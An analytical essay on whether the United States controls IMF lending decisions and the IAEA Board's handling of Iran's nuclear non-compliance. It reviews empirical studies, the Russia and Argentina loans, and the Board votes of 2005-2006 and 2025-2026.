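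The United States has much better access to loan negotiations than other members. Its director routinely interviews the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travel, and senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea in the 1990s. Stone argues that confidentiality and unanimous approval, which seem to protect the staff from interference, help the United States because they keep other members out while the IMF settles the terms.

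### How researchers measure alignment

Most studies use votes in the UN General Assembly to measure political alignment with the United States. Early ones counted how often a country voted with the United States, but that figure can change simply because the Assembly votes on different subjects. Newer studies use all the votes to estimate each state's position on a scale, called its ideal point, and measure the distance between a country's ideal point and that of the United States.

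This corrects for the changing agenda, but Assembly resolutions don't bind anyone, so a government's vote has few consequences for it. Votes also measure agreement with the United States rather than a country's importance to it. Egypt and Pakistan, for example, matter to the United States for strategic reasons, however they vote. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021) reports almost no correlation between a borrower's distance from the United States and the size of its IMF loans (−0.07) or the number of conditions (−0.03). These raw correlations don't account for the borrowers' economies, so they show only that any effect isn't obvious.

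American aid is a better sign of a country's importance to the United States because it costs the United States money. But aid goes mostly to poorer countries, which the IMF may treat differently for good reasons. Aid can also replace a favour from the IMF. Dreher and colleagues found that Security Council members friendly to the United States got American aid for their votes, while less friendly members got IMF loans, so using aid as the measure might identify the wrong countries.

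Other studies measure how much American banks have lent to a country, because the US government might intervene when a default would hurt those banks. But a default that endangers large banks can also spread to other countries, and the IMF exists partly to prevent that. A large IMF loan to such a country may be a favour to the banks, a proper use of the fund's money, or both.

### Stone's theory of informal control

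In Stone's theory, the IMF's large shareholders generally agree that borrowers should control their budgets, open their markets and reform their economies, and the IMF hires economists who want the same. The shareholders can therefore leave ordinary loans to the staff, under the formal rules. Governments' interests in trade conflict more permanently, which Stone thinks is why they have given the WTO much less discretion.

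The United States occasionally has an urgent interest in one borrower and wants the IMF to be lenient, so it takes temporary control of the negotiations. The other members hold more than four-fifths of the votes and could resist, but they usually accept this. The United States has good alternatives to working through the IMF, and the IMF is worth more to the other members if the United States stays involved. They also expect to disagree with it about only a few loans. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company by putting in more effort than the other owners.

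This arrangement breaks down if the United States intervenes too often. Each exception makes it harder for the IMF to convince other borrowers that it will stop paying them if they break their promises. In 2008, Stone thought the United States had already abused its position enough to damage the IMF's legitimacy.

The theory explains why weak states join an organization that a strong one can take over, since they get predictable treatment most of the time. But it can explain almost anything, because a lenient loan could be an American intervention and a strict one could be an ordinary case. Stone therefore predicted more specifically that American influence should reduce the conditions on a loan only when the borrower matters to the United States and is in serious financial trouble. A government with other ways to raise money would save its influence for a worse crisis.

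### The test on loan conditions

Stone tested these predictions with IMF records on the 96 countries that had programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, such as budget deficits, foreign debt and privatization, and counted how many categories the IMF was checking at each review. The average was about six. The count leaves out steps a government had to take before the Board approved the loan.

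Stone first estimated which countries would get an IMF programme. Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to have one approved, while aid from other rich countries made no clear difference. The 39 percent figure depends on a statistical model, because Stone could see only which programmes began, and not whether a country without one had been refused or had never asked.

For the conditions themselves, he let the effect of American aid vary with three signs of financial vulnerability. Leaving out a term for weak public administration, his estimate is:

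Effect of one more unit of aid = 0.0020 − 0.000014 × trade − 0.000027 × debt service − 0.000043 × short-term debt

The effect of aid is the approximate proportional change in the number of categories of conditions. For a typical borrower, trade is about 67% of GDP, debt service about 18% of exports, and short-term debt about 10% of all foreign debt. At these values the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and aid makes almost no difference. If debt service rises to 40% and short-term debt to 30%, the effect becomes about −0.0013, so a country with more aid faces fewer kinds of conditions.

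Among highly vulnerable countries with capable administrations, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation) cut the number of categories by a third. Among the least vulnerable countries with weak administrations, the same increase raised the number by about 20 percent, though few borrowers were in that position. Vulnerability had no effect on conditions in countries without American aid. Voting with the United States in the General Assembly had no effect on either approval or conditions.

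This pattern is better evidence than a simple link between aid and easy terms. If aid recipients got fewer conditions because they were poor or badly governed, for example, the gap should also appear when they were not short of money. However, the United States may give aid to countries whose collapse would endanger their neighbours, and IMF staff might want a quick agreement with those countries in a crisis even without American pressure, which would produce the same pattern.

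The results also count against the theory that IMF staff use loans to expand their own power. Staff with that aim should demand the most from the borrowers that most need money. Stone found no sign of this, but he did find that the IMF asked less of democracies, and about 2 percent less for each additional party in a governing coalition. The IMF therefore often softens its terms for reasons unrelated to the United States, so a short list of conditions is not enough to show American favour.

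### Waivers and what they cost the borrower

A government can also accept strict conditions and then fail to meet them. The IMF calls its firmest conditions performance criteria. If a borrower misses one, payments stop unless the Board grants a waiver. Park and Stone's *Lobbying for Conditionality* summarizes earlier work by Stone, who found that countries important to American foreign policy got more waivers and had shorter loan interruptions. Stone also found that France and Britain intervened for some of their former colonies in Africa. Elsewhere the United States was usually the only country to intervene, and it pushed back when Japan tried to influence the loans to Indonesia and South Korea.

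Stone's model of enforcement implies that this favour can hurt the country that receives it. In the model, every government is sometimes tempted to break its promises. The IMF can cut off a small borrower for a long time, but its main shareholders won't let it do that to an important one. The important borrower knows this and breaks its promises more often. Private lenders know it too, so they charge that country higher interest.

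Russia in the 1990s is Park and Stone's main example. It repeatedly promised reforms, failed to carry them out and received new loans, while American officials pressed senior IMF staff to make concessions. After the IMF announced its largest loan to Russia in July 1998, interest rates on Russian bonds rose sharply, and Russia defaulted on its domestic debt a few weeks later. Lenders may have concluded that the IMF would never enforce its terms, as Stone's theory implies, or that no loan could save the rouble by then.

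### Other large shareholders

The United States doesn't have enough votes to approve a loan alone. Copelovitch argues that the five largest traditional shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France) decide together. From 1983 to 2003, these countries' voting alignments with IMF borrowers were correlated at 0.75 to 0.94. A loan that seems to reward a borrower for voting with the United States could therefore equally be a reward for voting with Germany or Japan.

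To find out how much of the standard account survives, Copelovitch and Powers compared several measures of alignment. They argue that joining a treaty or an international organization commits a government for longer than a vote in the Assembly does. They followed up to 159 countries, in most tests from 1974 to 2014, and compared each country with itself over time. These are the changes they found when a country moved one standard deviation further from the United States:

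| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme | Size of loan | Weighted number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | −3.4 points | No clear change | +10 |
| Treaties | +5.7 points | About +60% | +10 |
| Membership of international organizations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Membership of organizations with strong powers over their members | No clear change | No clear change | +26 |

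If the United States got larger or more frequent loans for its friends, the entries in the first two columns of results should be negative. Only one is negative, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The treaty results suggest the opposite, but treaties are a questionable measure of friendship with the United States because it has stayed out of many that its allies joined.

The last column is more consistent with Stone, because countries further from the United States faced more conditions on three of the four measures. But on two of those three, distance from the average of the five large shareholders gave nearly the same result. Distance from the United States clearly did better only on UN votes.

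Copelovitch and Powers conclude that the evidence for American dominance is "mixed at best". This is fair for the number and size of loans, but their findings are weaker evidence against Stone's 2008 study, which examined loan conditions and predicted an effect only for vulnerable countries that matter to the United States. Copelovitch and Powers did not use aid as a measure or test whether the effect grows with vulnerability. Their averages could easily fail to show an effect confined to a few countries in crisis.

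Both theories can explain the IMF's lending to Mexico. In 1989 Britain and Germany delayed an increase in Mexico's IMF loan that the United States supported. This fits Stone's theory only if the United States did not have enough at stake. In 1995, after Mexico's currency collapsed, the Clinton administration proposed a $40 billion rescue, but Congress resisted. The Treasury found $20 billion elsewhere, and the IMF overrode European objections to provide the larger package that the United States wanted.

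Park and Stone count this as American control. Copelovitch and Powers think the other members gave way because the United States had shown that it could not do more alone, which left a larger gap for the IMF to fill. They see the American outside option as a weakness because European governments wanted the United States to spend its own money first. In both accounts, the United States mostly got what it asked for from the IMF. Deciding between them would require knowing whether European governments changed their minds about Mexico's needs or simply deferred.

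American help outside the IMF can also lead to easy loan terms without the United States putting any pressure on the IMF. If the US central bank has already lent dollars to a country, the country's crisis may be milder by the time the IMF steps in, and a smaller loan with fewer conditions may be enough.

### Banks and their lobbying

Private banks seem to push loan conditions in opposite directions. In *Money Talks*, Gould (2003) studied 249 IMF arrangements and argued that lenders who supplement the IMF's money can influence its conditions. The IMF rarely lends enough to cover a country's shortfall, so it needs banks to extend their loans, and the banks can ask for conditions that help them get repaid. Yet other studies find that countries that owe American banks a lot get larger IMF loans with fewer conditions.

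Park and Stone think both findings are right because banks want different things at different times. In normal times, banks want borrowers to open their financial markets and repay their debts. When a large debtor is close to default, the banks want a quick rescue. That urgency weakens the IMF's position in the negotiations, even though the banks don't ask for fewer conditions.

Park and Stone matched the lobbying reports that large American financial firms file under US law with conditions in IMF programmes the following year. When the firms filed more reports on banking issues, programmes had more of the conditions that banks favour. Programmes had fewer of these conditions when the firms lobbied more on all subjects or lobbied the House of Representatives more. Lobbying by firms outside finance had no comparable effect.

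The estimates are too large to take literally. An average amount of lobbying on banking, about three reports, goes with roughly 21 extra conditions on budgets, debt and finance, almost as many as the average programme contains. The estimate for labour-market conditions is 85 extra, or 159 percent of the average. The study has only 67 observations and does not correct for differences between countries in IMF programmes and those that stay out. Park and Stone (2025) have since moved to quarterly data, with negotiation dates and separate counts for lobbying of Congress and the Treasury. They still find that financial firms seek access to foreign markets and that urgent banking crises weaken the IMF's terms.

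Bank lobbying can also lead the United States to add loan conditions, whereas Stone had earlier predicted that American influence would only reduce them. In 1997 the US Treasury insisted that South Korea open its financial sector to foreign investors, after failing to get everything it wanted when South Korea joined the OECD. According to Park and Stone, IMF officials confirmed that the United States had also added conditions to Mexico's 1995 programme that it had not won in trade talks. Such conditions can also be a form of capture if they serve American firms and do little to end the crisis.

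### Argentina

The IMF's loans to Argentina in 2000 and 2001 are the best-documented case of American control. American banks had lent heavily there, and the Argentine government was struggling to keep the peso worth one dollar. In December 2000 the IMF agreed to enlarge Argentina's programme to about 500 percent of the country's quota. According to Park and Stone, the United States was the only G7 country in favour, but the others deferred to it.

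Argentina missed its targets almost at once. The IMF's regional staff wanted to suspend the programme, but management overruled them. By the time Board directors raised doubts in May 2001, G7 deputy finance ministers had already decided on a waiver. After Argentina missed more targets in August, the US Treasury took over the negotiations and persuaded the G7 to accept another $8 billion, which brought the programme to 800 percent of Argentina's quota. In December 2001 the government froze bank deposits and then fell, and in January 2002 Argentina abandoned the peso's link to the dollar. The loans had mainly given exposed banks time to withdraw their money.

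This is close to the definition of capture, because the IMF kept lending against its staff's advice, at the urging of the state whose banks stood to gain. Stone reports that the American government was divided, though, with the State Department and the National Security Council pushing for more lending while the Treasury was reluctant at first. The IMF's decision to overrule its staff is stronger evidence of capture than the bad outcome, since an honest attempt to prevent a collapse could also have failed.

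The current programme is harder to judge. In April 2025 the IMF approved a four-year, $20 billion loan to Argentina, equal to 479 percent of the country's quota, and paid out $12 billion immediately (IMF, 2025). It was Argentina's 23rd IMF programme, and the country was already the IMF's largest debtor (Rajan, 2025). The loan is large, but Indonesia's in 1997 and Mexico's in 1995 were larger relative to quota, at 490 and 679 percent. By paying 60 percent at once, the IMF left itself less money to withhold later.

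Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had built close ties to senior American officials by the time the IMF approved a $20 billion bailout for his country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *IMF board approves new US$20bil bailout for Argentina* (2025). In October 2025 the US Treasury agreed to a separate $20 billion currency swap with Argentina. These facts show that Argentina mattered to Washington, but not that American officials changed the IMF's terms. The swap might have reduced what Argentina needed from the IMF.

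The targets have since become easier. Morales (2026), in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*, reports that the 2026 target for the primary surplus, the budget balance before interest payments, was cut from 2.2 to 1.4 percent of output. In July 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in Buenos Aires that Argentina was in "a strong position" despite a missed fiscal target, according to MercoPress's *IMF chief says Argentina is in "a strong position"* (2026).

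Argentina has also made progress. When IMF staff agreed to the third review in October, they praised a surplus of 1.4 percent, slowing inflation and nearly $16 billion in reserve purchases during the year, according to 24EcoNews' *IMF approves Argentina disbursement as political doubts eclipse macro gains* (2026). That surplus meets the new goal but would have missed the old one. Perfil's *El FMI le puso fecha a la aprobación de los US$900 millones* (2026) reports that the Board plans to consider the next payment, of almost $900 million, in mid-December.

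The IMF might have lowered Argentina's target even without favouring the country, because it often adjusts programmes when circumstances change. If so, staff would have proposed the loan size and the lower target for economic reasons, before hearing from American officials. Borrowers with similar debts and progress but without Argentina's connections would have received the same treatment. Across many loans, American aid would make no difference to conditions or waivers, even for countries in serious trouble.

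There is some evidence that the IMF was just as lenient when Argentina had a government less friendly to Washington, which would also count against favouritism. In 2022 the IMF approved about $44 billion for the previous, left-leaning government, and it later waived missed targets for that government as well. The IMF may be reluctant to push its largest debtor into default, whoever is in power. If so, Argentina gets lenient treatment mostly because it owes so much, and American support may matter less now than it did in 2001.

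## The IAEA Board of Governors and the Iran file

Most of the evidence on the IMF concerns leniency towards governments that the United States wants to help, but critics of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, say the United States has used it against an adversary. On 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its nuclear safeguards agreement, and on 4 February 2006 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The United States had wanted both decisions since 2003. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) blamed the first on "pressure by certain powers".

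A safeguards agreement requires a state to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and to let inspectors check the declaration. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to have one. A state can break the agreement by hiding material or experiments, even if it is not trying to build a bomb. Iran broke its agreement, so the argument that powerful states captured the Board has to rest on how and when the Board responded.

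### Seats, votes and consensus

Thirteen of the Board's 35 members hold designated seats. Each year the outgoing Board gives these seats to the ten countries it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced country in any of the eight world regions with no country among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, choosing half of them each year. The United States has always had a designated seat, although no rule names it.

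Developing countries feared from the start that a few advanced states would run the Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history based on the IAEA's archives, describes a 1955 American draft that gave ten of 16 seats to designated members. Burma warned of a "monopoly", and an Indian delegate predicted "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a major uranium producer, replied that without the producers there would be no agency. Designated members now have a much smaller share of the seats, but a 1999 amendment on the elected seats has still not taken effect.

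Each of the Board's 35 members has one vote, and none has a veto. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions need more yes votes than no votes, and abstentions don't count. The budget and the appointment of the Director General, who heads the secretariat, need two-thirds of the votes cast. Any power index would therefore give the United States and Ghana the same share of power, one thirty-fifth each.

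The United States has many allies on the Board. In September 2005, NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia held 15 of the 35 seats. The United States also pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, according to FDD (2021), a Washington research institute.

The Board usually decides by consensus. Before September 2005 it had voted on a resolution only twice in two decades, both times about North Korea, according to Rediff's *India votes to refer Iran to UNSC* (2005). Consensus lets reluctant members ask for a weaker text in return for not objecting. Sponsors who call a vote can keep a stronger text, but they show the state concerned how divided the Board is.

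### What must follow a finding

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, sets out what happens when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections until 2005, describes the steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has not complied, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It may later suspend the state's membership rights.

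The Statute's article on non-compliance makes reporting mandatory. It says the Board "shall report the non-compliance", as New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* points out. But it sets no deadline and does not define how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance. Findlay's *Proliferation Alert!* (2015), a study of every case up to that time, concludes that none followed the process in the Statute.

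The Board can choose whether to call a breach non-compliance and when to report it. A state that wanted to sway the IAEA would find these two decisions the easiest to influence, since changing what inspectors find in a soil sample is much harder.

### What the inspectors found

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group described a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran admitted the following February that it was building two enrichment plants there, one for about 1,000 centrifuges and the other for more than 50,000. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope used in reactor fuel or, at much higher levels, in bombs. Building the plants in secret was not itself a breach, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA at the time did not require it to declare a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

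Iran had broken its agreement by using undeclared uranium. The evidence is in the IAEA reports that Annan forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006). In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. From 1981 to 1993 it also carried out unreported experiments in uranium conversion, which turns processed ore into the gas that centrifuges use.

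Iran changed its account of its centrifuges several times in 2003. In June it told inspectors that research had begun in 1997 and had never involved nuclear material. IAEA experts judged this impossible, given how advanced the machines at Natanz were. In August Iran moved the starting date back to 1985. In October it admitted that it had fed uranium gas into centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, in 1999 and 2002. Iranian officials had earlier blamed leaking valves for the missing gas.

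In March 2003, inspectors asked to take samples at Kalaye, but Iran refused. When it allowed sampling five months later, it had already removed the equipment and renovated part of a building. The IAEA concluded that Iran had done this to hide the use of nuclear material.

The inspectors also reported evidence in Iran's favour. They judged Iran's explanation of how it had designed its conversion plant to be credible. In September 2005 they reported that test results tended to support its claim that most of the highly enriched uranium found on its equipment had come from abroad. An IAEA under American control would have had little reason to publish these findings.

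### Two years without a finding

In September 2003 the Board gave Iran until the end of October to disclose everything. The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany then flew to Tehran, where Iran agreed to cooperate with the inspectors, suspend enrichment and accept more intrusive inspections. When the Board met again in November, the United States wanted a finding of non-compliance. The Europeans did not want to lose the deal they had just made, and the Board deplored Iran's breaches without calling them non-compliance.

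The Board adopted four more resolutions on Iran in 2004. The European deal broke down that June, when Iran announced that it would make centrifuges again. In November the two sides reached a new deal in Paris, and Iran agreed to suspend all enrichment-related work while they negotiated a long-term settlement.

On 1 August 2005, days before the Europeans were due to present their proposal for that settlement, Iran told the IAEA that it would restart uranium conversion. According to Langenbach, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iran then complained of "prolonged and fruitless negotiations", removed the IAEA's seals and began feeding uranium into the plant. The Board urged Iran to stop, and the Europeans began pressing for action at the Security Council.

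Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that the Board took more than two years to reach a formal finding on Iran, longer than it had taken in the earlier cases of Iraq, Romania and North Korea. If the United States had controlled the Board, it would presumably have got the finding it wanted in 2003.

### ElBaradei's third term

During the European negotiations, the United States also tried to replace the head of the secretariat, Mohamed ElBaradei. An Egyptian lawyer, he had been Director General since 1997, and his second term was due to end in late 2005. He had contradicted American claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion. In November 2003 he reported that he had so far found no evidence that Iran's hidden work was part of a weapons programme.

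American officials argued publicly that nobody should lead a UN agency for more than two terms. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was looking for material to use against him. The administration also considered possible successors, including Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, but no rival candidate came forward.

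If all 35 members vote, a Director General needs 24 votes, so 12 members can block an appointment. The United States needed 11 others to block ElBaradei's reappointment and did not find them. In June 2005 he met the American Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, and the United States dropped its objection. The Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later. There is no public evidence that he promised anything in return.

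The United States used its veto to block a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali at the UN in 1996, but on the IAEA Board it had only one vote. The two-thirds rule can also hold up candidates whom many members want. Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head* reports that Yukiya Amano of Japan, the leading candidate to succeed ElBaradei in 2009, was one vote short after two days of voting. He later won.

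### The vote of September 2005

The Europeans' first draft in September 2005 would have sent Iran's case to the Security Council. Russia and China wanted the IAEA to keep handling it, and several other members wanted more time for diplomacy. The sponsors took out the immediate referral, but last-minute talks on an even milder text failed to win Russian and Chinese support. The resolution passed with 22 votes in favour, Venezuela voting against and 12 members abstaining.

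In the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2005), the Board found that Iran's breaches "constitute non compliance" but put off deciding when to report them. It referred to a November 2003 inspection report for the details, so the facts behind the finding were nearly two years old. The Board also noted that Iran had since made good progress in correcting the breaches.

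The main change was that Iran had restarted conversion, but the Board itself acknowledged that Iran's promise to suspend this work was voluntary. Iran's old breaches had already given the Board legal grounds for the finding, but it chose not to make it until the collapse of the European talks gave its members a political reason to. This suggests that Iran could have avoided the finding by continuing a suspension it had no legal duty to maintain, although that does not make the finding wrong.

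Iran put pressure on Board members too. It threatened economic retaliation, and within a month of the vote it had banned imports from several countries that had supported the resolution.

### The vote of February 2006

In January 2006 Iran resumed research on centrifuges. The Europeans called a special meeting of the Board, which on 4 February voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

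Ten seats had changed hands since September, so comparing the totals doesn't show how many governments changed their position. The table separates the members that took part in both votes from those that held the ten other seats. The roll calls are from IAEA (2005) and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

| | September 2005: for, against, abstained | February 2006: for, against, abstained |
|---|---|---|
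| The 25 members that voted both times | 17, 1, 7 | 22, 1, 2 |
| The ten seats that changed hands | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 2, 3 |
| Whole Board | 22, 1, 12 | 27, 3, 5 |

The increase came entirely from Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had abstained in September and now voted yes. No member moved the other way. The new members made the Board slightly less favourable to the United States, because Cuba and Syria joined and voted no.

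Russia and China agreed to support the resolution on 30 January, at a meeting with the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Under the compromise described in Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board would report Iran immediately, but the Security Council would not act until after the Board's next meeting in March. For months before that, the United States and the Europeans had also supported a Russian proposal to enrich Iran's uranium at a jointly owned plant in Russia. Russia would have gained business and a central role in the settlement if Iran had accepted, and the Americans expected Russia to move closer to their position if Iran refused.

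Other members got changes to the text. Varadarajan reports in *The IAEA votes to refer Iran* that non-aligned countries added a statement that suspending enrichment was voluntary and not legally binding. Egypt insisted on a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which was aimed at Israel's nuclear weapons. The United States resisted but eventually accepted a version of it.

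There is less evidence about why Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen changed their votes. They may have had little reason to keep abstaining once Russia and China had settled. This was ordinary bargaining, in which the United States made concessions to get broad support. The other 22 supporters could have outvoted the rest of the Board without the five governments that switched, but the United States also needed Russia and China not to veto whatever the Security Council did next.

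The Security Council acted on the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) describes several resolutions between 2006 and 2010 that required Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate fully with the IAEA. Russia and China consented to these resolutions, which made Iran's earlier voluntary commitments legally binding.

### India and the nuclear deal

India's vote in September 2005 is the best evidence that the United States put pressure on Board members. In July President George W. Bush had promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would try to open civilian nuclear trade with India. Such trade would be a large exception to American policy, since India had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT, and Congress had to change the law before it could begin. At a congressional hearing on 8 September, Representative Tom Lantos warned that India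 would face serious consequences if it disregarded American concerns about Iran.

Sixteen days later India voted for the finding. Lewis (2005), in *IAEA BoG Refers Iran … Kinda*, called the vote notable because Washington had put so much pressure on New Delhi. The Indian government denied that it had changed its position on Iran or taken sides. It said the sponsors had met its main concern by postponing the referral to the Security Council.

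That explains why India might have voted for a resolution it disliked, but later the same day India also issued a statement disputing the finding that Iran was in non-compliance, according to Kerr in *IAEA Unlikely to Refer Iran to Security Council*. A government that disputes a finding within hours of voting for it was probably not persuaded by the evidence. India could have abstained, as Brazil and South Africa did.

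American officials made the link to the nuclear deal more openly before the second vote. In January 2006 the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, said in an interview that the deal would die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India objected to the remark, and the State Department described it as his personal opinion. India then voted against Iran again. Varadarajan pointed out that the vote contradicted India's long-standing position that nobody can require a state to accept obligations it has not agreed to. India had made that argument in 1998, when the Security Council urged it to join the NPT after its nuclear tests.

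A year later Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official for nonproliferation during both votes, said in New Delhi that India's votes had been "coerced". He had left the government by then and may have exaggerated American influence to show that the nuclear deal had brought results. But he was in a position to know what the United States had told India, and his account fits what Lantos and Mulford said publicly at the time.

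Indian leaders gave another reason. Singh told parliament in February 2006 that India had a security interest because the secret trade in nuclear technology had its source in India's neighbourhood. He meant Pakistan, whose leading centrifuge scientist, A. Q. Khan, had run the network that supplied Iran. India also did not want another nuclear-armed state in the region. These motives were probably real, but they had existed for years and don't explain why India disputed the finding.

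The United States therefore probably changed India's vote, but the resolution would have passed anyway. If India had voted no in September, the count would have been 21 to 2, and if all 12 abstaining members had also voted no, it would have been 21 to 14. India's vote was still useful because Iran had counted on India's support, and because the vote made it harder for Iran to present the dispute as one between rich and developing countries.

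### South Korea and Egypt

Two other countries admitted breaching their safeguards agreements at about the same time, and the Board treated them much more gently. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in 1982. The quantities were tiny, but some of the uranium reached 77 percent purity, much closer to weapons grade than anything inspectors had then shown Iran to have produced. In November 2004 the Board, which included South Korea at the time, expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

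In early 2005, the Director General reported Egypt to the Board for "repeated failures to report nuclear material and facilities" (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The Board again made no finding.

These decisions explain why experts count the cases of non-compliance differently. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counts six. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight, including South Korea and Egypt, where a single report satisfied the Board.

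There were good reasons to treat Iran more severely. It had hidden a much larger programme for about 18 years and was building a plant for 50,000 centrifuges, while South Korea's laser experiments, which it disclosed itself, had produced only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium. In the summary of *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt calls the South Korean and Egyptian cases less worrying but still significant.

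However, the Board had not excused small or admitted breaches before. In 1992 it reported Romania to the Security Council after the country's new government disclosed an old experiment with a tiny quantity of plutonium. In March 2004, three months after Libya gave up its weapons programme, the Board found it in non-compliance but praised it for cooperating. The Board could have treated South Korea and Egypt the same way, by finding them in non-compliance and reporting them to the Council for information.

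The Board therefore seems to have departed from its standards by being too lenient with South Korea and Egypt, not by being too harsh with Iran. South Korea was an American ally and Egypt was one of the largest recipients of American aid, so this leniency looks more like capture than the finding against Iran does. But there is little evidence that the United States arranged it. A finding against South Korea would have made the American case against Iran easier to defend, and Iran has since used the inconsistency in its own defence. Many other members were also friendly with both countries and did not want to embarrass them.

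### Pressure without capture

The United States had informal control over some Board members' votes, and it also influenced what the Board knew. By January 2006 inspectors were asking Iran about alleged studies of high explosives and a missile warhead. Their questions were based partly on documents from American intelligence. Iran called the allegations baseless. The inspectors could check such documents against their own findings, but they had no independent way to obtain them.

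The invasion of Iraq limited this influence. Malaysia then led the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. A Malaysian source told Kerr in October 2005 that the group would rely on the IAEA's reports and not on an "individual country", apparently referring to the United States' disregard for UN inspectors before the war. American officials therefore had to persuade these members with evidence from the IAEA, whose head they had just tried to remove.

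The Board's 2005 finding against Iran would count as capture only if it went against the Board's mandate or standards. It did not, because inspectors had documented serious breaches and Iran had admitted most of them. The Statute arguably required the Board to act in 2003, so the delay departed further from the rules than the finding did, and the United States had opposed the delay. The European governments that drafted the 2005 resolution had resisted one in 2003. Russia and China supported reporting Iran to the Security Council, although neither had any interest in helping the United States dominate the IAEA.

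Broad support is weaker evidence than it looks, since some of it came from pressure and concessions. It shows that most governments could accept the finding, but they might also have accepted a decision not to make one. American and European pressure probably affected the timing, because the Board acted when negotiations failed and not when inspectors reported the breaches. The Board put off the report in September 2005 and again in November. The US government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains that this was to give Iran another chance at diplomacy. The Board was using a duty to report as a bargaining tool, which was a questionable way to apply the Statute, but the members did this together, and the United States would have preferred to move faster.

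### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The Board found Iran in non-compliance a second time twenty years later. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is dated 12 June 2025, but Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026. In a later resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board only recalled the earlier finding.

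The new finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors had concluded that three of the sites belonged to a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had given no credible explanations since 2019. As in 2005, the Board was acting on old activities, but this time the breach was Iran's recent failure to cooperate.

| Vote | Main decision | For | Against | Abstained |
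|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demanded information on Iran's uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Recalled the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

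Two members did not vote in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette. In September 2026, one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

Support for the resolutions grew between November 2025 and September 2026. Board membership changes only at the annual General Conference, so the same 35 countries were on the Board for the last three votes in the table. A net four members must have switched from abstaining to voting yes. The texts differed, but Iran had also kept inspectors away from its bombed enrichment plants throughout that time. The IAEA could not account for a stockpile that had included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further.

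The most important change since 2006 was that Russia and China, which had supported the first report to the Security Council, voted against the second, as did Niger (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). They also joined Iran in a statement that the decision lacked a legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter. This time, the American and European sponsors offered no compromise that Russia and China accepted. Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, so the report had little prospect of leading to new measures.

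The sponsors argued that the Board had no choice, calling reporting a "mandatory obligation" in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. The Statute does require the report, but the same statement lists the meetings since June 2025 at which the Board had put it off. The sponsors had been willing to postpone the report for 15 months, and the only reason they gave for its new urgency was that waiting had not worked.

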